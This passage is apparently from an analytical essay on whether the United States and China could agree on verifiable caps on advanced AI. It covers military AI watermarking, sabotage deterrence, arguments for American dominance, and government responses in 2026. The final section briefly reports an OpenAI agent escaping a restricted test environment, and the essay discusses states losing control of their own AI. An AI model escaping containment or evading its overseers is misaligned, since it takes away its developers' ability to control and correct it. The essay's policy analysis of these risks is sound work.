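Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, propose another way to control military systems. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would require military AI to have features such as watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies might comply to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from valuable markets. The requirement would make military AI easier to tell from civilian AI, and therefore easier to regulate, but it would not itself cap anything. The members would also need a way to find military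 systems that lacked the required features.

### Whether the threat of sabotage makes a lead less valuable

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that a state could safely use a very large lead. They argue that its rival would act before being permanently overtaken. The rival could spy on the leading project, corrupt its training with a cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

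If they are right, the leader gives up less by accepting a cap than it seems to, because trying to use the rest of its lead would provoke an attack. The threat of attack could also make inspections more attractive to the leader, since a rival has less reason to attack if it can see that no project would give the leader a decisive advantage.

The main doubt is whether a rival would notice the danger in time. Unlike a nuclear attack, a software breakthrough may be invisible from outside the data centre. A rival relying on poor intelligence could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

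Sabotage may also cause only a delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran later installed many more. AI developers keep backup copies of their work, so they might recover faster.

Bombing data centres in the United States would do more damage, but it would mean attacking a nuclear power. China might reasonably decide that living with an American lead was safer. If Fearon is right that China's nuclear weapons would still deter an invasion, China would have even less reason to attack.

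A frightened government might still attack, and Mueller considers three ways to prevent this. The leading state can protect or hide its AI projects, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival through openness and shared technology. The threat of retaliation is a poor deterrent against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Only reassurance resembles a treaty, and a leading state that trusts its defences may prefer to spend its money on them.

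Sabotage is therefore a reason to discount the lead, but probably only slightly. Cyberattacks are the most plausible form of sabotage, and the United States seems to have better AI for both attack and defense.

Kreps questions whether slowing down would make an attack less likely. She argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period before AGI in which neither side knows what the other can do, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Brundage replies that racing encourages companies and countries to neglect safety and security, and that the consequences get worse as AI becomes more capable. Kreps's argument counts against a cap that states cannot verify, but good inspections would reduce the uncertainty that worries her, if the two governments could agree to them.

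### The case for American dominance

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that the United States should not accept any formally binding limits on its AI. They regard technological dominance as a key part of American security. In their view, AI already strengthens cyber defence and makes the armed forces more efficient, so slowing its development would harm American defence. They also think other democracies would be better off under American leadership than if China set the terms.

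They expect authoritarian states to join a treaty and cheat, or to stay out and catch up while the United States complies. They also think countries will not agree on what "safe" AI means, and that developers will not grant the deep access to models and data that inspectors would need. They support talks on AI safety, but say it would be "foolish" for the United States to constrain itself.

The objection about access is the strongest, because nobody has yet tested a system that could check advanced AI without exposing its secrets. It is also a good argument against a one-sided American pause. But McBride and Thierer go too far when they say that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". The Soviet Union cheated on biological weapons but destroyed its banned missiles under the INF Treaty, which had inspections. A mutual cap that both sides could verify would not require the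 United States to trust China.

They also do not address the possibility that the United States might lose control of its own AI. They answer fears about democracy and about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but mention "end-of-the-world scenarios" only in passing. If p is close to zero, this omission does not matter and dominance is worth protecting. If p is 20 per cent, the leading state may be in more danger from its own laboratories than from China's, because it will probably build the riskiest systems first.

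### What governments did after the summer of 2026

After one of its agents escaped from a restricted test environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, a pause that by its own account had "a real competitive cost". Altman also asked the UN Security Council for shared international standards that month. Companies benefit from looking responsible, but a pause that hurts a company's competitive position is better evidence of concern than a speech.

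The American government mostly asked companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

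There are some signs that governments might go further. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. California sued OpenAI in November over the July attack, alleging inadequate safeguards. Amodei now wants legislation to limit how fast AI can improve itself. But these measures would restrain companies, and an American law would not restrain China.

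The main change between the two governments is the channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The channel suggests they take accidents more seriously than before, but it doesn't limit what either can build. In November the United States tightened its chip controls and still preferred voluntary norms for autonomous weapons.

Fear of losing control has therefore changed what governments discuss and what they ask of companies, but not yet what they will accept for their own armed forces. The July attack hurt nobody, so it was not comparable to the Cuban missile crisis, which made Cold War leaders take arms control seriously. A worse incident might persuade Washington and Beijing to negotiate a cap. But it might also convince each that it needed better AI to defend against the next incident, especially if neither could tell whether the other was responsible.
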